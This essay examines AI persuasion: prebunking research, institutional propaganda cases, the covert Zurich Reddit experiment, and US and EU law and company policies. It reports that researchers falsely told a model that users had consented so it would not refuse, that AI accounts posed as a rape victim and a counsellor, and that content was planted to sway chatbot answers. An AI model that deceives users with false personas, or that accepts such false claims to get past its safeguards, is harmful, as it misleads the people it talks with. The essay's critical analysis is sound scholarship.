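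Someone has to know what a rumour claims before they can write a lesson against it, and when chatbots spread rumours in private conversations, often nobody will. Linegar and colleagues produced their lessons by giving an AI model published articles that promoted each rumour. If a chatbot tells each voter a different story, there are no such articles to use. Researchers could question popular assistants as a voter might and record the answers. This should work for an assistant that treats everyone alike, but it could miss a campaign's chatbot that contacts only selected people.

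An attacker can also learn from the defence. Guo and colleagues examined this by having a language model write 2,000 false claims, some using the knowledge of persuasion strategies that their briefing teaches. Another model, simulating readers, gave claims written without this knowledge an average believability rating of 2.68 out of 7, and the best-informed versions 2.94. When the simulated readers got the full briefing, their average rating of the best-informed versions fell to 2.36, below the 2.68 that the uninformed claims received without a briefing.

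The briefing helped the defender more than the attacker, but the test favoured the defender in two ways. The readers were language models, which had gained several times as much from the briefing as people did. The attacker also couldn't see which claims failed and rewrite them. Real persuaders can automate that rewriting, much as Hackenburg and colleagues automated the choice of replies, but a school can't revise its lessons between one message and the next.

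The defence may be able to scale because persuaders keep returning to the same strategies, so a lesson on those strategies doesn't need a new version for every rumour. An attacker who avoids the familiar strategies may also have to use weaker ones. Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbots did become less persuasive when they had to hide what they were doing.

How much this helps in conversation is still unknown. Guo and colleagues drew their strategies from fact-checked claims that were short, public and mostly false, whereas a chatbot may give ten helpful answers and one slanted one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that most prebunking research used static material, so it is unclear whether the lessons carry over when manipulative replies are mixed with useful ones and the user has to act before the conversation ends. Their own trial of briefings was too small to settle this. Until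 a large trial does, strategy lessons seem better suited to supplementing warnings in the chat window than to replacing them.

### Who checks the teacher?

An AI that taught millions of people what to distrust would itself have great influence over public opinion. The election chatbot took its basic facts mainly from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that the team is now working with state officials on chatbots that explain each state's laws and procedures. Officials are the obvious source on how to register or where to vote, but a less suitable one on whether they have made mistakes. Voter rolls do contain some dead people, for example, because removing them takes time. A good lesson would include this fact and explain why it doesn't mean that anyone voted in their names, while a careless one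 would teach people to dismiss the whole subject.

Teaching systems also make factual errors, some of which were kept out of the trials. Rani and colleagues tested their system on 55 news items before the study and removed the six it misjudged, so participants had a more reliable tutor than they would have had outside the study. The image-checking system on which Jaidka and colleagues based their chatbot was wrong on about 12 percent of a standard test set. Newer models should do better, but a system that taught millions of people would still mislead many of them, and those who came to rely on it might not notice.

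Testing before release can catch some harm, as it did with PERIL's video on collective blame. One trial can reveal a fault in a video because every viewer sees the same thing, but a chatbot gives each person a different lesson, so a trial of a few thousand conversations could miss a fault that appears only with certain topics or users. The developer can also change the model later without anyone repeating the trial.

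User ratings would be a poor check. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. An outside auditor could regularly test a random sample of users on true and false claims, including true claims that embarrass the tutor's sponsor, and publish the results. The auditor would also need to see the tutor's instructions and sources. Making these public would let attackers read them too. Guo and colleagues share their labelled claims and prompts only on request, for fear of misuse. That is a sensible precaution for a research dataset, but if a public tutor kept its instructions secret, its users would have to take its neutrality on trust.

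## Institutions that persuade for causes they believe in, and the rules that restrain them

People would need less protection from AI persuasion if governments, campaigns and researchers chose not to use it. Most of those tempted to use it think their cause is good, and some are right. A wartime agency, an army and a research team have all used persuasion while hiding its source, and all three had some kind of official approval.

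### The Committee on Public Information

President Wilson created the Committee on Public Information by executive order, with no other approval process, in April 1917, a week after the United States entered the First World War. Its members were three cabinet secretaries and a civilian chairman, the journalist George Creel. As Journalism History's *Hamilton Podcast* (2021) recounts, no law governed the censorship that was the Committee's first concern, and nobody had specified what information it should provide.

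In *How We Advertised America*, Creel (1920) wrote that the country needed a passionate belief in its cause to weld the people into "one white-hot mass". He counted 75 million pamphlets distributed at home and 755,190 speeches by volunteers known as the Four Minute Men. He wrote that "we did not call it propaganda" because the Germans had given the word a bad name. He considered the work "educational and informative throughout" and thought the case for war was so strong that it needed only facts.

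Hamilton (2020) draws on archives in *Manipulating the Masses* to give a different account. The Committee regularly sanitised news and distorted facts. It praised openness while setting up front organisations, some of which passed for grassroots groups, and abroad it secretly subsidised news outlets and bribed journalists. Creel's own book, published in 1920, lists among the Committee's achievements 23 "societies and leagues" that it organised and directed for particular classes and language groups. An immigrant who joined one in 1918 may not have known that the Committee ran it.

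The Committee also spread forged documents that it probably believed were genuine. In 1918 its representative in Petrograd, Edgar Sisson, obtained 68 documents that seemed to prove that Lenin and Trotsky were German agents. The New York Evening Post challenged them within a week of their release. Two prominent scholars examined the documents for the Committee and declared most of them genuine, and the Committee distributed 137,000 copies of a pamphlet based on them. In 1956 the diplomat and historian George Kennan showed that they were forgeries. Creel's confidence in his case did not protect the Committee from this mistake, since his staff had little reason to look for faults in documents that fitted the case so well.

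Congress abolished the Committee in June 1919. The resentment it left helped produce the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which closed when most of its board came to support the next war. Hamilton argues that the United States never again had a single propaganda ministry, but that the Committee's functions survived in offices across the government.

### A campaign against a vaccine

In the spring of 2020 the US military began a secret social media campaign against Chinese medical aid to the Philippines. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 Twitter accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. One account posted that the virus and the vaccine both came from China, so nobody should trust China. In Central Asia and the Middle East, military accounts told Muslims that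 Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible even if it did.

Military leaders wanted to stop China from gaining influence through the pandemic. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan. The Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had asked Beijing for early access to vaccines and promised in the same speech not to challenge China in the South China Sea. The United States was giving its own citizens priority for vaccines, so, a senior officer told Reuters, "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's."

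At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. A few years earlier they could probably have stopped the plan, because the Pentagon then needed an embassy's approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass diplomats when the target was China or Russia, and Congress had explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones. The campaign seems to have followed the rules of the time, which no longer required approval from the officials most likely to refuse it.

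Stopping the military's propaganda campaign took about a year. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily spotted the fake accounts. The military promised to stop spreading COVID propaganda but continued. President Biden's National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021, but Reuters found deceptive posts about COVID from that summer.

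Nobody knows how much harm the posts did. Reuters could not determine how many people saw them or whether anyone died as a result. Only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated in June 2021, but vaccines had been available for little more than three months, and an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made people wary. This uncertainty is a poor excuse for the planners, who took the risk without trying to measure it, and one of them said they "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

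*Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024) reports that the Pentagon defended the campaign on the day Reuters published its investigation. But Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document, dated eleven days later, in which the Pentagon conceded "some missteps" to the Philippine government and called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities". A spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the Philippine posts that Reuters had quoted, and declined to say whether contractors were.

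By then the Pentagon had cancelled parts of Esper's order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats, and the new policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations. The Pentagon's audit also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for failing to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work. After a review like this, an institution may behave better or may hide its activities better, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

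### Unlabelled AI on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

The university described the wider project as a study of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports the researchers' explanation that earlier experiments used paid volunteers in artificial settings. They argued that people who have consented to a persuasion study can't show how unsuspecting users behave. The gap is real, and critics of the survey experiments on chatbots make a similar point.

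*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the system. For some posts, one language model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Other models drafted 16 replies, and another judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before one of the team's accounts posted it. The forum's moderators found accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said in the instructions for inferring personal details that users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers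 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* points out that this was false. The researchers presumably included the claim to keep the model from refusing.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not follow this advice and run the experiment as designed. The advice was not binding, and they did not follow it. In their summary, they wrote simply that the committee had approved the study.

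Replies that drew on the poster's personal details won a delta 18 percent of the time, and generic AI replies 17 percent. A model trained on past winning comments won one 9 percent of the time, and human commenters 3 percent. Personal information added almost nothing, as in the British experiments. The comparison with humans is less secure, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but left out the more than half that were later deleted. The invented life stories are a bigger problem. A chatbot posing as a rape survivor has an authority on sexual violence that an honest chatbot would lack, so the experiment can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments rather than its lies.

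The researchers also reported that no user had ever raised a suspicion of AI. But within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their original 34 accounts from all other users. Something about those accounts had alerted the platform but not individual readers.

The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days, Reddit had announced formal legal demands and the researchers had decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers are responsible. The committee had examined the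 plan but could not enforce its advice, and the university said that nobody working on the comments was on its staff by the time they appeared. The university has since promised to review such experiments more strictly and to consult online communities beforehand.

The Zurich team could have studied the question in other ways. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* notes that OpenAI had used material from the same forum but asked recruited testers to evaluate the replies. This avoids deceiving anyone, but it loses the unsuspecting audience the Zurich team wanted. As a compromise, the team could have asked members of a forum to agree to several months in which some unlabelled comments would come from AI. Members would have been somewhat more alert than usual, though probably less so as the weeks passed. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they would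 have refused to take part, but the researchers could have looked for a forum that agreed, or built one.

### Chatbots in use since 2024

Some politicians and health researchers already use persuasive chatbots openly. Takahiro Anno, an engineer running for governor of Tokyo in 2024, put an AI version of himself on YouTube, where it answered thousands of voters' questions. He lost, but won a seat in Japan's upper house the following year. In a trial in China published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, some parents could ask a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. Within two weeks, about 7 percent of them got a daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with under 2 percent of other parents. In both cases, people could tell they were talking to an AI and had some idea of its purpose.

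Governments have also shown interest in less open methods. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for profiling people and running lifelike AI personas. The documents suggested that the system had been used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the company denied building a network of such personas. That same month, The Intercept reported that a US Special Operations Command wish list for contractors included AI agents that could influence foreign audiences. The list shows the command's intention but doesn't show that a working system existed.

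An operator can also try to influence a chatbot that belongs to someone else. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, registered as a foreign agent for Israel. Its $6 million contract included publishing websites and other content meant to affect what chatbots such as ChatGPT say. US law requires the filing to be public, but a person who asks a chatbot about Gaza has no reason to look for it, and both she and the chatbot's developer may be unable to tell whether the contract affected the answer.

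Apart from the vaccine trial, there is little evidence that any of these efforts changed minds. Governments and campaigns went ahead with them without waiting for researchers to establish how well AI persuasion works.

### Why institutions don't hold back

People who believe in a message tend to regard it as information. Creel thought he was educating the public, and the Zurich researchers described their experiment as an "ethical scenario" because the forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments. In the podcast, Hamilton quotes an entry on propaganda that a British propagandist wrote for the Encyclopaedia Britannica after the war. According to the entry, propagandists may sincerely expect to benefit their audience, but they act for their own cause, whether or not it is worthy. Hamilton contrasts this with giving people facts and letting them decide.

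The distinction between teaching and campaigning is hard for an institution to apply to itself, because somebody has to choose which facts to present. A better sign is whether it volunteers facts that hurt its case. A health ministry that is really teaching parents about a vaccine will mention the common side effects before they ask. If its chatbot mentions them only when asked, the ministry has started to campaign, even if every answer is accurate.

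Another reason is fear of rivals who won't restrain themselves. The Pentagon pointed to Chinese disinformation, and the Zurich team to the "bad actors" who would use AI in secret anyway. The fear is often justified, but it is a reason to act against the rival, not to copy the rival's methods. Attacking Sinovac didn't refute the story that an American had brought the virus to Wuhan, and it gave Filipinos a second false story. A former State Department official who opposed the campaign told Reuters, "We're stooping lower than the Chinese and we should not be doing that."

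In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect and also made people think worse of the campaign that ran it. Compared with people who saw only a label identifying the AI, those who saw the full disclosure rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable and supported penalties against it 0.35 points more strongly. The label alone did not make people think worse of the campaign.

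A campaign that discloses its purpose would therefore have to reach about twice as many people to change opinion as much as one that hides it, and would annoy some of them. The label that the law requires doesn't hurt the campaign or help the user, so most campaigns, if given the choice, will use the label rather than disclose their purpose.

The study may overstate or understate how much disclosure would hurt a real campaign. Participants may have been reacting to the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal, and a more honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who reads that a chatbot wants to change her mind can close the window. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a dilemma for governments, which could use chatbots to inform people and build support but might damage their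 own standing by disclosing that they do.

In the British experiment, disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies by the researchers' estimates. At least some of those policies were probably good ideas, so disclosure seems to weaken persuasion for good causes too. This counts against Clyde Miller's 1939 claim, which Schiffrin quotes, that analysing propaganda "cannot hurt propaganda for a cause that we consider 'good.'" Institutions that believe in their cause can't be expected to give up persuasive power just because disclosure is right, so it matters what the law requires them to do.

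### American law

Since the early 1950s, Congress has forbidden federal agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised, but it has never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets the phrase as covering self-promotion by agencies, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. It defines covert propaganda as material that an agency produced or paid for without telling the audience.

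In 2004, the GAO applied the rule to a ready-made television report praising a new Medicare drug benefit. The Department of Health and Human Services had sent the report to stations, which broadcast it as news. It ended with a woman who worked for a contractor saying that she was Karen Ryan, reporting from Washington. The GAO ruled that the report was covert propaganda because viewers could not tell that the government had made it. The following year, the GAO ruled against the Department of Education, which had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote a school reform law.

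The closest precedent for AI accounts is a 2015 case involving the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wrote a message supporting its own clean-water rule and used a service called Thunderclap to post it simultaneously from the social media accounts of 980 supporters. The message could have reached about 1.8 million people, and it read as if the supporters had written it. The Government Accountability Office called this covert propaganda, even though the supporters were real and had agreed to take part. By the same reasoning, an agency that promoted its policy through AI accounts posing as citizens would be breaking the law.

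Enforcement is weak. The GAO usually investigates after a member of Congress complains, by which time the campaign is over. An agency that has broken the rule must report the illegal spending to the president and Congress. In theory officials can face criminal charges under the law on unauthorised spending, but no such charges are known. In 2005 the Justice Department also told agencies that they need not follow the GAO's reading of the ban. Its opinion echoed Creel's defence, holding that the ban did not cover purely informational videos, even if viewers didn't know who had made them. Congress responded that spring by requiring agencies to identify themselves in ready-made news reports.

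The ban also doesn't require agencies to tell the whole truth. In an earlier ruling in 2004, the GAO found that leaflets and advertisements about the same Medicare benefit had notable omissions but were legal because people could see who had produced them. An agency may therefore present facts selectively as long as it identifies itself as the source.

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences about the United States, through broadcasts such as Voice of America. Congress later barred the department from distributing that material at home. A 2012 amendment lifted part of this bar, so Americans can now ask for programmes made for foreigners. The State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America still may not spend money to influence public opinion in the United States, so the amendment did not legalise propaganda against Americans, although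 critics often say it did. The act never applied to the Pentagon, which is under a separate, similar ban.

All these rules protect Americans. Reuters found no evidence that the campaign against Sinovac targeted people in the United States, so none of the rules prevented it. An order from the White House finally stopped it, after a complaint from a company whose rules the campaign was breaking.

### European law

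The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label and its sponsor's name, and a notice must show how much the sponsor paid and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Advertisers need explicit consent to use personal data for targeting, and may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's yearly turnover.

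This is close to the intent disclosure that worked in Britain, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, and they would like lawmakers to borrow its approach. The early results are a reason for caution. Google and Meta judged the rules too burdensome and stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, so parties lost two of their largest channels for labelled advertising. A disclosure rule can make the overall mix of political messages less honest if it makes honest campaigning harder while undisclosed accounts carry on as before.

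The AI Act deals with chatbots more directly, in two articles that leave a wide gap between them. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban might well cover a chatbot that used lies to talk people out of medical treatment. It almost certainly would not cover one that used selected facts to shift opinions on a housing policy by 12 points, because a regulator would struggle to show an impaired decision or significant harm.

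Article 50 covers many more chatbots but requires much less. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the British experiment, nearly everyone knew without being told, so a provider could argue that it needed no label. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment by hand, so a similar project in the EU might try to use that exception, but a team posting under invented names would have trouble claiming that it had taken responsibility.

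AI systems meant to influence how people vote also count as "high-risk" under the act, which means they must be tested and documented. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a European army could run its own version of the Philippine campaign with chatbots without breaking the act.

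### Company policies

AI companies can act faster than regulators and across borders. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. In January 2024, under an earlier version of this rule, the company suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The chatbot had disclosed that it was an AI, and Phillips's supporters had paid for it. The rule thus stopped an open use of AI persuasion, and open uses are the easiest to find.

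In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower rules against deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting individual voters. The narrower rules seem better in principle because they distinguish a candidate who wants help with a speech from one who wants a thousand fake supporters. But they are harder to enforce, because a request for a persuasive paragraph looks the same from either candidate.

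The models don't reliably enforce these policies. In 2023 The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages for particular groups of voters although the rules forbade it. In the persuasion experiments, too, most models argued for whatever the researchers told them to. The Zurich team got its profiles by telling the model that everyone had consented. A model can't check such a statement, so anyone willing to lie can get around a policy that relies on the model's judgement. Campaigns can also use models whose weights are free to download, in which case the developer has no account to suspend.

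Usage policies mainly bind customers, not the company itself. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and began publishing those instructions. People noticed the change because the claims were so out of place. If it had slanted only the answers to relevant questions, it might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the instructions helps, but a developer can also train a slant into a model, and the published instructions would not show it.

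### When persuasion might be acceptable

One view is that institutions may use AI persuasion for public health, or against conspiracy theories, if what the AI says is true and its purpose is disclosed. The debunking experiments support this, because chatbots still changed people's minds when they were required to be accurate, and when people knew their purpose in advance. If a chatbot with a disclosed purpose gets more girls vaccinated against a virus that causes cancer, a health service that refuses to use it for fear of seeming manipulative will save fewer lives.

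The opposing view is that powerful institutions should avoid AI persuasion even when it is truthful and disclosed, because they can be wrong, and a more persuasive tool spreads their mistakes further. An honest health chatbot in 1961 would have argued for the yearly chest X-rays that McGuire's students believed in, and would have won over sceptics whose doubts were sound. A poster with the same message would have persuaded fewer of them.

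The objection is strongest for governments. They are supposed to learn from public opinion whether their policies are acceptable. If a ministry can raise support for its bill by ten points through chatbot conversations with voters, the next poll partly measures how persuasive the chatbot is. Governments have always tried to persuade the public, so this is a difference of degree, but the degree matters when one system can talk with everybody at once.

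Three tests could separate acceptable persuasion from unacceptable persuasion: whether it is true, whether it is disclosed, and whether the persuader would let opponents use the same method. The older cases show what each test adds.

| Case | Was it true? | Was it disclosed? | Would the persuader accept it from opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Public Information | Partly, with slanted news and a forgery | Some of it, but not the front groups or bribes | No, it condemned German propaganda |
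| Campaign against Sinovac | Some doubts were fair in 2020, but the posts went far beyond them | No | No, the Pentagon objected to China's disinformation |
| Zurich experiment | The personas were false | Only afterwards | No, the team urged platforms to detect such accounts |

A test of truthfulness is harder to apply than it looks. In early 2020 it was fair to say that nobody had yet proved China's vaccines safe. The military began with that doubt, but within months it was calling Chinese supplies fake. Checking individual statements would have caught the later posts, but it would not catch a chatbot that misleads with accurate claims, as one sometimes did in the conspiracy experiments. A useful test has to cover whether the audience ends up with a fair picture, and the institution doing the persuading should not be the one to judge that. An outside body would need to see the chatbot's instructions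 and a sample of its conversations, and to check what it tends to leave out.

Disclosure is easier to check, and it makes other checks possible, because critics can't examine a campaign they don't know about. It needs to cover who is paying and what the chatbot is trying to achieve, as well as the fact that it is an AI. Disclosure only reduces a campaign's influence, so it can't by itself make a misleading campaign acceptable.

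The third test's advantage over the other two is that people can apply it without first agreeing on who is right. All three persuaders in the table fail it, judged by their own statements. The Zurich team ends its summary by asking platforms to build defences against AI accounts like the ones it was running. A public health agency can apply the test in advance by asking whether it would accept a disclosed and accurate chatbot from a group that opposes vaccines. If the agency would want that chatbot banned, it should ask which feature it objects to and whether its own chatbot has the same one.

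This test has a weakness, because permission to persuade is of little use without the means to do it. When one side has far more means than the other, an equal right to persuade mostly protects the stronger side. A government can allow its critics to build chatbots while it alone has the health records, the official website and everyone's phone number. A company with hundreds of millions of users can give a start-up the same permission.

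It therefore makes sense to judge powerful institutions more strictly and to consider who starts the conversation. A chatbot on a health service's website does well on all three tests if it states its purpose and volunteers the known risks. Parents choose to bring their questions to it, and they can also ask a doctor. A ministry that sends chatbots to citizens to build support for its own bill does badly, even if every sentence is true and the ministry is named as the source, because nobody asked for the conversation and the opposition can't match the effort. Election campaigns fall in between. Rival parties can usually buy similar tools, and voters expect campaigns to be partisan, so disclosed chatbots that stick to accurate claims seem tolerable, at least where spending limits keep one side from holding most of the conversations.
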